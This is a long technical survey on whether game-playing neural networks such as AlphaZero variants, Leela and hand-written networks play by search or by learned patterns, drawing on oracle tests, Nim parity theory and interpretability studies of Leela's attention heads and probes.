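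| Connect Four | with oracle labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | with oracle labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | with oracle labels | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The zeros for Connect Four are not very surprising, because a game lasted about 36 plies. If each move matched with probability 0.785, independently of the others, only about one game in 6,000 would contain no miss. Even a network that matched 98 per cent of the time would play only about half its games without a miss. Some of the misses also did not change the result, because they only delayed a win.

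Other misses were serious. In the game that Kong and colleagues print, the network opened in the sixth column instead of the centre, which turned a win into a loss. The standard network's first miss came, on average, within the first two plies. Training with oracle labels delayed it to about the sixth ply.

In Chomp, the standard method failed on rectangular boards but made no mistakes in the sample games on square 9×9 and 10×10 boards. The printed moves suggest that this is because square boards have a simple winning method, which the network followed exactly. The first player bites off everything except the top row and the left column, leaving two arms of equal length joined at the poisoned corner, and then copies each of the opponent's bites on the other arm. No such copying rule is known for a 9×10 board.

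The network trained with oracle labels played perfectly in all 60 of its own games on the 10×11 board, but it found a best move in only 29 of 35 random positions on the same board. Its knowledge resembled a weak solution, reliable along the lines it normally plays and less so elsewhere. Training on the oracle's answers also makes the oracle a less independent test of the network.

Kong and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's training signal is too weak for it to learn exact play. The value network learns from final results, which the players' mistakes distort. In the standard Connect Four games, the player to move went on to win from 14 per cent of the positions that the oracle counted as lost for that player, so the network was trained on the wrong result for those positions. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because the proportion was slightly higher, at 17 per cent, for the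 version that played better.

### The same game with a larger training budget

*Approximate value iteration* avoids using final results as the lesson for every position. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a network that only estimates values. For each position s that comes up in self-play, the program tries every legal move a, asks the network for the value V of the position T(s, a) that results, and sets the target

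y(s) = maximum over a of −V(T(s, a)).

If a move ends the game, the actual result replaces the estimate. Training then moves the network's value for s towards y(s). This is close to retrograde analysis with a network in place of the table. Correct values enter at finished positions and spread backward one ply at a time, but approximately, and only through positions that self-play reaches. The oracle is used only to grade the trained network.

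To choose a move, the program again tries each legal move and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off. This one-ply external search needs at most seven evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex on a 7×7 board.

Boige and colleagues compared this program with AlphaZero versions that used between 32 and 512 simulations per move. In both games its values were closer to the oracle's than those of any AlphaZero version. They also had each program play complete games against a perfect solver and counted how often it got a worse result than the opening position allowed. In Hex the simpler program had the lowest error rate, and in Connect Four it came close to the best AlphaZero versions. In direct matches against the 512-simulation AlphaZero, with a win worth +1 and a loss −1, it averaged −0.09 per game in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex. Training it on Connect Four took about two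 hours, compared with two days for that AlphaZero version, though the training runs used a mixture of machines.

Both studies tested AlphaZero on Connect Four. Kong and colleagues generated 14,000 games for training, or roughly half a million positions, while Boige and colleagues gave each of their methods about 154 million positions, some 300 times as many. The low match rate that Kong and colleagues found may therefore be due more to short training than to any flaw in the method. Comparing the studies can't settle this, because Boige and colleagues did not measure how often single moves match the oracle, and the networks also differed in design. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the cause.

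There was no practical oracle to compare the simpler method with in Othello or 9×9 Go. In both games, it lost to a published AlphaZero-style program that used 200 simulations per move. But the program played better when Boige and colleagues put the simpler method's values into its search.

### Why Nim is hard

Anyone who knows the rule for Nim can play it perfectly with pencil and paper, yet it is surprisingly hard for networks to learn. Nim and Chomp are *impartial* games, in which both players have the same moves available. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2026) starts from Riis's earlier experiments with Bei Zhou, in which AlphaZero-style learning got worse as Nim boards grew.

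Nim is hard for neural networks because each binary digit of the Nim sum is a *parity*, meaning it depends on whether the number of 1s among the corresponding digits of all the piles is odd or even. If the digits are random, a network that misses even one of them can do no better than guess, because changing that digit always reverses the answer. In chess, an extra queen is good evidence of a win even if the network has missed several other features of the position.

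Riis turns this into a theorem about a restricted kind of network with a fixed number of layers. Each unit switches on when a weighted sum of yes-or-no inputs, some of them negated, reaches a threshold. The weights can't be negative, and both weights and thresholds come from a fixed list that stays the same however many piles there are. This fixes the smallest weight and the largest threshold, so some fixed number of active inputs is always enough to switch a unit on. We can therefore rewrite each unit as a list of small combinations of inputs, any one of which is sufficient. Stacking a fixed number of these layers gives a circuit in the class AC⁰. Such circuits have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, and their total size grows only polynomially with the input. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that no such circuits can compute parity for inputs of every length.

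Playing Nim well requires computing parity. Suppose one pile holds 2 counters and every other pile holds 0 or 1. The only winning move is to reduce the pile of 2 to the parity of the rest. With piles of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the parity is 1, so the player takes one counter and leaves four piles of 1. With piles of 2, 1 and 1, the parity is 0, so the player takes the whole pile of 2. A network that always found the winning move would have computed the parity of the other piles, which the restricted networks can't do once there are enough piles.

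The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary networks, which use both positive and negative weights and have thresholds that can grow with the number of inputs, so they can compute parity in a few layers. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why AlphaZero struggled on any particular board, and Riis doesn't present it as a limit on what training can achieve.

### Three ways around parity

One of the three remedies Riis proposes is to give the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just left piles of 3, 5 and 6, whose Nim sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to a 4. The new Nim sum is the exclusive or of 5 and 4, which is 1, so the network only has to compare the old and new sizes of the pile that changed. Reducing the 3 to a 2 restores the sum to zero, because the exclusive or of 3 and 2 is also 1. With this method the network can keep a winning position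 won, but it can't find the first winning move from an arbitrary position.

Another remedy is to play the game out several times, each time under a different simple rule, and record who wins. For example, if both sides always take a single counter, the winner depends on whether the total number of counters is odd, which gives the last digit of the Nim sum. Other rules give the other digits. The remaining option is a *recurrent* network, which reads the piles one at a time and updates a running Nim sum. Each step is easy, but the number of steps grows with the number of piles.

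To test the effect of the previous position, Riis trained two networks on a million examples from Nim with 20 piles of up to 15 counters. The labels were the correct replies after an opponent's move from a position with a Nim sum of zero. The network that received only the current position chose a winning move about 8 per cent of the time. The one that received both positions stayed near 54 per cent for a while, when nearly all its errors were only in the last binary digit, and then passed 99.9 per cent. This was one training run with perfect labels, so it doesn't show that a network would discover the method through self-play. Riis has not trained a recurrent network on the task.

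Kong and colleagues tried a version of the first remedy on rectangular Chomp boards by giving the network the three most recent positions. It did not help, and on the 9×10 board the match rate fell from 60.9 to 48.3 per cent. They point out that a move in Nim changes one pile, while a bite in Chomp can shorten many rows at once, so comparing successive positions doesn't reduce the problem to a simple local change.

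## Does perfect play show that a network searches?

Perfect play doesn't show that a network searches, because machines that work in quite different ways can all play perfectly. An example is three hypothetical machines that play the counter-taking game from piles of up to 21 counters. Each move takes one, two or three counters, and the player to move loses exactly when the pile is a multiple of four.

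One machine is a lookup table with 21 entries, such as "5: take 1" and "6: take 2". Another follows the rule "leave a multiple of four": it divides the pile by four and takes as many counters as the remainder. The third is a full search, which plays out every sequence of moves to the end and picks a winning move. When every move loses, all three machines take three counters.

Every winnable pile has exactly one winning move, so the machines always play alike. Each would get a perfect score when checked against an oracle, and the test can't be extended to tell them apart because it already covers every position. Timing would tell them apart, because a simple search goes through all 223,317 ways to play out a game from 21 counters. But a network that picks its move in a single forward pass does the same amount of arithmetic in every position, so its speed doesn't show whether it searches.

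Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so a system can play perfectly without being one. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined programmers listing every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. A simple machine then finds the conversations that match what has been typed so far, picks one, and types its next sentence. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He also described a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone judging him by his moves would credit him with the grandmasters' calculations.

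Some of Block's critics object that such a machine would be impossibly large. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) considers how long a conversation one could sustain within physical limits. The objection partly applies to games. A network with ten million parameters couldn't store a separate answer for each of Connect Four's 4.5 trillion positions, so if it played them all perfectly, it would need a more compact method. But that method might be a set of rules rather than search, and for a small chess ending a table is practical.

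### Where the three machines differ

Suppose the search stops after three plies and counts every unfinished game as even. It still plays perfectly up to a pile of 8. From 5, for example, it takes one counter, because whatever the opponent then takes, it can take the rest. From 9 the right move is again to take one, but that win takes five plies, so the search rates all three moves as even. If it breaks ties by taking three counters, it leaves 6, and the opponent can win. If it breaks ties by taking one, it gets 9 right by luck and makes its first mistake at 10. A five-ply search that breaks ties by taking three makes its first mistake at 13.

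Changing the rules is another way to tell the machines apart. In the lecture notes *Game Theory*, Ferguson also solves the version in which players take one, three or four counters. The player to move now loses if the pile size divided by seven leaves a remainder of 0 or 2. From a pile of 5, the only winning move is to take three, which leaves two counters, and the opponent can take only one. A player following the old rule would still take one counter and leave four, which the opponent could take all at once.

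| Machine | Original game, pile of 9 | Changed game, pile of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | takes 1, wins | takes 1, loses |
| Rule "leave a multiple of four" | takes 1, wins | takes 1, loses |
| Full search, given the new moves | takes 1, wins | takes 3, wins |
| Full search, old moves built in | takes 1, wins | takes 1, loses |
| Three-ply search, given the new moves | takes 3, loses | takes 3, wins |

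Failing this test doesn't rule out search, because a search with the old moves built into its code makes the same mistake as the table and the rule. A machine could also pass without searching, by storing Ferguson's rule for each version of the game and applying the one that fits the permitted moves.

### Networks written by hand

Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so it is hard to say what a given pattern of play shows about it. In November 2026, Garrido Merchán avoided this problem by studying ten game-playing networks that had not been trained. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote every weight from the rules of the games. It could run code while it worked and solve small games exhaustively.

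The networks use units that output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU. If x₁ to xₖ are 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1))

outputs 1 only when all k conditions are true. With three conditions, for instance, it computes 3 − 2 = 1 if all of them hold and 2 − 2 = 0 if one fails. The network uses such units to score each possible move. An urgent condition, such as "this move wins at once", adds so many points that all the less urgent ones together can't outweigh it. Where these priorities pick a wrong move, Claude could add a unit that switches on in that one position and supplies the right move.

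Garrido Merchán checked the networks against oracles that shared no code with them. Six networks played perfectly from every position their games can reach. They covered three-pile Nim, Wythoff's game (a relative of Nim), tic-tac-toe, a small version of Dots and Boxes, and small boards of Connect Four and Othello. The Connect Four network handled 104,399 positions, of which only 751 needed a stored exception. The Nim network needed none, because two units are enough to compute the exclusive or of two binary digits:

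XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

Wythoff's game also has an exact rule, but it depends on the golden ratio, which is irrational, and the network couldn't compute the rule with a fixed number of these units. Instead, it stored 57 entries for 64 positions.

These networks evaluate the immediate consequences of moves, but none of them plays out a line of moves. The Nim network, for example, checks whether each possible move would leave a Nim sum of zero. On a generous definition, that is a search one ply deep. Garrido Merchán doesn't count it as search, because no part of the network processes its own output.

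### From one good move to a whole plan

The remaining networks did much worse. Two of them played the chess endings king and rook against king, which takes up to 16 moves to win, and king and queen against king, which takes up to 10.

| Measure | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen move is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Gives mate when one move is enough | 84.9% | 100% |
| Chosen move shortens the distance to mate | 6.99% | 39.06% |
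| Complete games that end in checkmate | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The first three measures cover every legal position with the network to move, 175,168 in the rook ending and 144,508 in the queen ending. The last measure comes from 3,000 games in each ending, in which the lone king always made the reply worst for the network. The network lost its rook in 58.5 per cent of the rook games. In nine-tenths of the queen games, it kept its queen but ran out of moves before giving mate.

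Garrido Merchán concludes that the hand-written method is exact when one pass can verify that a move is right, but fails when a player has to combine many such moves into a plan. Another part of the same study shows that a network can win these endings without searching.

Claude Opus 5 independently repeated the exercise and built two networks for each ending. One used hand-written priorities, like the originals, and could force mate against every defence from only 8.66 per cent of the rook positions and 29.16 per cent of the queen positions. The other stored the exact distance to mate for every position. It forced mate from all of them, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen, the most that perfect play can require. This network also chooses each move in one forward pass, without any search. A retrograde program did the long calculation earlier, when it computed the table.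 To someone who saw only its games, the network would appear to plan up to sixteen moves ahead without error.

The poor results therefore reflect the compact rules that the language models managed to write. They don't show that a network of this kind can't play the endings well.

### What the searching opponent isolates

Full-size Connect Four and Othello have too many positions for a list of exceptions, so the networks for these games relied on priorities alone. They won more than 99 per cent of Connect Four games and about 87 per cent of Othello games against an opponent that moved at random. They lost all 1,600 games against programs that searched four plies in Connect Four and three in Othello.

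Comparing a network with a searching opponent is most informative when both evaluate positions in the same way, because if the opponent then wins, the search must be the reason. In the study's abstract, Garrido Merchán describes such a comparison, in which an opponent with the network's own evaluation and two plies of search wins every game. But in the main experiments, the opponents searched three or four plies and used separately written evaluations, so some of their advantage may have come from judging positions better.

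The repeat studies do include two-ply opponents, and results against them vary widely. An Othello network written by the language model Grok 4.7 won 20 of its 40 games against a two-ply opponent, but the same model's next attempt lost all 40. Claude Opus 5's networks won 33 per cent of their games against a two-ply opponent in Connect Four and 51 per cent in Othello. A little search clearly helps a player with a simple evaluation, but these results can't show how much of the difference is due to search alone. Garrido Merchán leaves an experiment that varies only the search depth for future work.

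In one of the repeat studies, a second run of Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly made it illegal for the lone king to capture an undefended rook, both in its network and in the oracle meant to check it. The network and the oracle agreed on every position, and the mistake became apparent only when the network played complete games.

The study's biggest limitation here is that training may not find a solution that a language model can write, as in the difficulty Riis describes with Nim. Trained networks can also do far better than hand-written priorities. The strong Leela network that Haque and colleagues tested without search made almost no mistakes in three-piece endings, though the test used an easier standard, which only required each move to keep the result.

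### Errors in deep and rare positions

Researchers can still get some evidence about how a network works from its behaviour, by looking at where it goes wrong or changing the conditions of play. A search that stops at a fixed depth should make mistakes mainly in positions that need a longer calculation, as the three-ply machine does from 9 onward. In Haque and colleagues' tests, Leela's errors roughly followed this pattern when the engine used external search, but the network alone showed no such trend. A sharp rise in errors just beyond a certain depth is therefore some evidence of a search with that limit.

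However, the hand-written chess networks don't search, and they also do well when mate is one move away and badly when it is far off. Long plans give any player more chances to go wrong. Positions far from mate may also be rarer in the training data, so an experimenter should compare positions of different depths that are equally common there. A network that searches deeply enough to solve every test position would show no drop in accuracy with depth, so the absence of a drop doesn't rule out search.

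Errors concentrated in rare positions suggest that a network relies on patterns from its training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a 270-million-parameter network that they trained to imitate the choices of Stockfish, the search-based engine, on about half a billion positions. Before training, they removed every position with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour.

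The network solved 58.8 per cent of ordinary puzzles from start to finish, and 54.7 per cent of puzzles with the combinations that were new to it. On artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90.2 per cent of its moves were legal but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. The 2 per cent figure probably understates how well the network plays, because White has so much extra material on these boards that many different moves should win. The smallest boards have seven pieces, so a tablebase could show how often the network turned a won position into a draw or a loss.

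Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, which keeps the normal aim of chess but shuffles the pieces on the back row. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it also played humans, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that people also depend on familiar openings, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. The network's apparent weakness in unfamiliar positions therefore depends partly on its opponent.

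A searching network can also have trouble with rare positions. If it looks three plies ahead and then judges the resulting positions with learned patterns, its choice depends on how accurate those patterns are. A network can do well in unfamiliar positions without searching, since the rule "leave a multiple of four" also works for a pile of a million counters.

### Extra computation and changed rules

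A network that plays better when it can compute for longer before moving may be using the extra time to search. For example, searching five plies instead of three lets the search machine win from piles of 9, 10 and 11. Taufeeque and colleagues recount that such an improvement was the basis for an earlier claim that a Sokoban network plans.

Extra time also helps repeated calculations other than search. A recurrent network that only keeps a running Nim sum as it reads twenty piles one at a time would play badly if stopped after ten piles and perfectly after all twenty. Search doesn't always improve with more time either. In the KataGo results, additional search made play worse. The test also can't be applied to a network that always uses a single forward pass, because its computation time can't be varied.

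A player that adapts at once to new rules probably has some representation of what its moves lead to. Psychologists test people in a similar way. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which participants learn two sequences of three images, each followed by a reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, before choosing between the two starting images. Researchers have traditionally taken a changed preference as a sign of *model-based* learning, or predicting what will follow from each choice.

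Stored predictions can produce the same change without any planning at the moment of choice. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes a method that, in simplified form, values a situation s as

V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) R(s′).

R(s′) is the reward expected in situation s′, and M(s, s′) is a stored estimate of how much time the learner will spend there after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. Suppose the left door has always led to the kitchen and the right door to the garden. If someone moves the food from the kitchen to the garden, the learner only has to update R to prefer the right door immediately. If someone rearranges the corridors instead, M is out of date and the learner goes to the wrong place. Adapting to a new goal is therefore weaker evidence of planning than adapting to new moves. In the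 simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), habits could also look like planning under some conditions in the two-step task, another common test.

The opposite error, mistaking a program that searches for one that doesn't, can also happen with real programs. In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. Stockfish is one of the strongest searching programs, but its standard version can't play Horde because its goal of checkmate is built in, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a version adapted to chess variants. Their own network finished last against five weakened copies of that version, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. The network's input describes only the board and the state of play, so nothing in it could indicate that Black's goal had changed.

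A fairer test would give the network the list of permitted moves as input. In the counter-taking game, researchers could train it on many different lists and hold back the list 1, 3 and 4. A network that had only memorised answers for the training lists should fail. One that passed might be searching, but it might also work upward from an empty pile and label each size as won or lost, as retrograde analysis does. Given a pile of 5, it would label 0 and 2 as lost and take three counters to leave 2, without following any line of play from 5. Researchers would have to examine the network's intermediate computations to tell these two methods apart.

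## What do probes and interventions find inside a chess network?

Research on look-ahead inside strong chess networks began with a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues. Jenner told Filan in *38.3* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team would ideally have found a search tree inside Leela's policy network. They settled for asking more broadly whether the network looks ahead at all.

Leela's network is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models, but it processes squares of the board instead of chunks of text. Its output stage scores a move using only two squares, the one the piece leaves and its *target square*, where it lands. The researchers guessed that the network would store later moves in the same way. In the knight puzzle, the knight lands on g6 on ply 1 and the rook lands on h4 on ply 3, so g6 is the ply-1 square and h4 is the ply-3 square. If they were right,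 h4 should hold information about the rook move.

Leela normally receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. The team retrained it slightly to work from the current position alone, so that they could alter a board without inventing a history for it. The retrained network played as well as the original.

### Puzzles that defeat a weaker network

The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and an annotated line of at least three plies. Early results on tactical puzzles were noisy and often small, and Jenner suspected that many could be solved by simple pattern matching. The team therefore used Little Demon 2, a network with 390,000 parameters (Leela's has 109 million), and dropped every puzzle in which it gave any of the solver's moves more than 10 per cent probability. Leela had to give each of the solver's moves at least 50 per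 cent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was close to forced. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on Black's choice, so there would be no single move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 per cent) passed.

For each puzzle, the team also needed an almost identical board on which the winning move no longer works. The difference was meant to be one that a crude heuristic would miss. A program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10 per cent but barely lowered the small network's score for it. It rejected changes that created an even better move, such as capturing an undefended queen. From the rest, it chose the change that least affected the small network's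 move ranking.

### Patching one square at a time

The researchers patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the damage to the winning move as the fall in its *log odds*,

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the network gives the move. A probability of 50 per cent has log odds of 0.

In layer 10, patching the ply-3 square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding the altered square and the ply-1 and ply-3 squares. Those maxima averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 37 per cent. The comparison is demanding because the other squares have 61 chances to produce a large effect.

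The important square changes from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle, the altered square, h6, matters most in the early layers because the two inputs differ nowhere else. The rook's future square, h4, becomes important in the middle layers. In the late layers the important square is g6, where the output stage reads the score of the knight move that Leela plays. Information about the altered piece therefore seems to reach h4 before it reaches g6.

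Individual puzzles differ widely from the average. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect, while in others a probability of 50 or 60 per cent falls to about 10 per cent. Jenner had looked at some of the failures and could explain many of them, but conceded that this might not convince readers.

The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the solver's first move. The two squares are the same in 83 per cent of the filtered puzzles, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, but in only 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The main results therefore describe sacrifices better than chess tactics in general.

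### One number out of 1.5 million

In a transformer, *attention heads* carry information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head assigns a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. That makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head, and about 1.5 million across Leela's 360 heads.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the ply-3 square to the ply-1 square. When the team set only that weight to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a probability falling from 50 per cent to less than 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

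It is hard to explain why a single weight can matter so much unless the later square matters to the present move. But the effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this head can't be the whole mechanism. In puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square, the result reverses, and the other 4,095 weights matter more than the single one.

Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. The team identified 22 whose weights connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected these heads help work out what a piece would do once it reached its future square. To test this, they took puzzles with lines longer than three plies and blocked the information leaving the ply-3 square through the heads for the piece that moves there. If a rook was to land on h4, for example, they blocked the information leaving h4 through the rook heads. They left open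 the connection to the rook's starting square so the network could still represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information leaving a random square, had little effect.

### A probe for the later move

The team also trained a probe to find the ply-3 square from the network's activations. The probe starts from the ply-1 square, t₁, and gives every square y a score. Leaving out a constant that is the same for all squares, the score is

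score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁).

Here h_y is the list of activations on square y, h_t₁ is the list on the ply-1 square, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The calculation copies how an attention head computes the weight between two squares. The probe predicts the square with the highest score.

After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92 per cent of the held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. It might still be combining simpler facts, such as which squares each piece attacks, into a prediction that Leela never makes.

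Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the pattern that the probe had learned often damaged Leela's play, but so did other changes to the activations. The team also had no experiment in which adding such a pattern made Leela play towards a different future move. The interventions show that the network uses information on particular squares, but connecting that information with future moves requires an argument. The two kinds of evidence are stronger together than separately because they point to the same square.

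### Lines of five and seven plies

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network but examined moves further along the line. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares where the moves land, numbering each new square as it appears. The knight puzzle belongs to type 112, because its first two plies land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In type 123, all three plies land on different squares.

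The results depended heavily on the puzzle type. L12H12 was the most important head in type 112 but mattered less in the others, and no single head mattered much in type 123. In five-ply puzzles of type 11223, where the opponent captures on the solver's landing square twice in a row, patching the ply-5 square had a strong effect. Patching it had almost no effect in type 11233, where the solver's last move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in the rest.

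Evidence for ply 7 is weak, though it is much better for plies 3 and 5. Patching the ply-7 square had a small effect in most types, and a probe could predict that square only slightly better from Leela than from a network with random weights. Seven plies is therefore a generous estimate of how far Leela looks ahead.

Cruz also found that the order of the effects was much the same at plies 3 and 5, and to some extent at ply 7. The effect was usually strongest when the opponent had just captured on the solver's previous landing square and weakest when the solver landed where the opponent had just moved. L12H12 therefore responded to similar patterns at different depths, which we wouldn't expect if the network had learned a separate trick for each depth. This suggests that Leela reuses a mechanism. But the mechanism seems to be specialised for certain kinds of line, because a general procedure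 for playing out moves would be less likely to depend on whether the opponent captures on a particular square. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Probes could also decode the opponent's moves from the activations, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same for ply 2, the opponent's first reply, and weren't sure why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the solver's first move look any worse.

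### Does the network compare lines?

These results each concern a single line, but internal search also requires alternatives. To look for them, Cruz selected puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each first move had to be followed by a reply and a second move that Leela gave at least 70 per cent, and the two lines had to use different squares. Of just over four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these criteria.

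Patching the ply-3 square of either line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela considers both lines. It does suggest that each first move depends on the later square in its own line. But the move probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability. The result would be the same if two separate pattern detectors each scored one move and nothing compared the lines before the output stage.

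An unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan avoids this problem because it used Leela's predicted chance of winning. In a few positions with two ways to begin a mating attack, disrupting one left the predicted chance high, while disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects would suggest. A search should behave this way, since a position is won if any one move wins. But a learned rule that either attack is enough would give the same result. The team also never found a way to run the test on many puzzles.

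In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a newer Leela network, BT4, by training substitutes for the parts of each layer. These substitutes approximate the original calculations with only a few units active at a time. The units, called *features*, are easier to interpret than raw activations. For instance, one is active only on squares that hold the player's own pawns, and another marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank.

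The researchers took the network's two most probable moves in each position, suppressed features one at a time, and recorded how each move's probability changed. They called the features that most influenced a move its pathway and compared the top 100 for each move. They measured overlap as the number of features in both pathways divided by the number in at least one. Overlap averaged 7 per cent across random positions, so the pathways shared about 13 of their 100 features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.6 per cent. In those positions, suppressing a feature changed later features in its own pathway by 67 per cent on average and features in the other pathway by 2 per cent.

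Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. A network that generated several candidates and evaluated them side by side could well look like this inside, but so could a collection of pattern detectors, each tuned to a different kind of move. The output stage also encourages separation, because it scores each move from that move's own two squares. If the pathways hardly affect each other, most of the comparison must happen when the output stage turns the scores into probabilities. Whether this very simple form of choosing counts as search depends on whether each pathway works out what would happen after its move, and the overlap figures don't show whether it does.

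In the researchers' main case study, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. It prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent, and gives another queen capture 26.1 per cent. The pathway for the mating move contains some of the right facts, including that a bishop on d3 supports the queen. When the researchers copied the feature for an opposing rook's defence onto h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent, as it should if a rook really defended that square.

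Removing White's pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7 per cent, and suppressing the feature that registers this pawn raised it to 90.6 per cent. A procedure that tried each legal move and checked for mate would give the same answer with or without the pawn. Leela's training doesn't specifically reward the fastest win, so if the other captures also win, choosing one of them would only delay the win. Still, the network's preference in this position depends on something other than a reliable one-ply check for mate.

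### The case for learned patterns

In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, an exchange with Jenner, the forum author p.b. argues that patching can't distinguish look-ahead from recognition of patterns that span several moves. p.b.'s example is the knight puzzle. A network could learn that knight to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Further training would add exceptions, because the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had learned all this would also need information about h4, so disrupting that square would spoil its choice too.

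According to p.b., look-ahead and pattern matching differ in how the network obtained the information. Look-ahead is a general procedure that should work on combinations absent from training, while a pattern has to be learned with all its exceptions. Jenner replied that the two lie on a continuous range. A network might know the pattern only for a king on h8, or also for its mirror image on a8, for rook mates on any file, or for attacks that trap a queen instead of a king. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing attention heads that do similar work across many kinds of position.

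To test the idea, p.b. collected chess problems from a German association of problem composers. Composed problems are unlike ordinary games, so stored patterns should help less. After checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. kept 1,895 problems in which White had only one winning move, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them.

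Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although human solvers and search programs find longer mates harder. Its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40 per cent in the mates it solved and 30 per cent in those it missed, regardless of their length. When White was far behind in material, the average fell to around zero, even when Leela had picked the right move. If the network had found the mate, it should have predicted a win despite the missing pieces.

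The finding about length is the weaker part of this case because, as p.b. points out, the composer of a short problem has to put the surprise into the first move, while a long problem can begin quietly. Short problems may therefore be harder to guess for reasons unrelated to calculation. The predicted chances are harder to explain away. A mate in two takes only three plies, which is within the range where Jenner's team and Cruz found their clearest effects. If Leela were following those lines to the end, its predicted chances should have been higher for a mate in two than for a mate in eight, which takes fifteen plies.

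Jenner answered that Leela probably wasn't looking ahead in these problems. They may be so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. The filter in the original study was meant to remove such cases. Jenner predicted that, on p.b.'s problems, the small network would also give some probability to the right first move. Leela would be less confident and would often get later moves wrong after finding the first, and the patching effects should be smaller. These predictions are easy to test, but Jenner added that smaller patching effects could have other explanations.

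In an appendix to the original study, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions but measured the predicted chance of winning instead of the probability of the move. The results were similar, so on their puzzles both outputs depend on information stored on the ply-3 square. This makes it less likely that Leela picked those moves independently of the expected result. But a fall in the predicted chance of winning doesn't establish that Leela had recognised a forced win.

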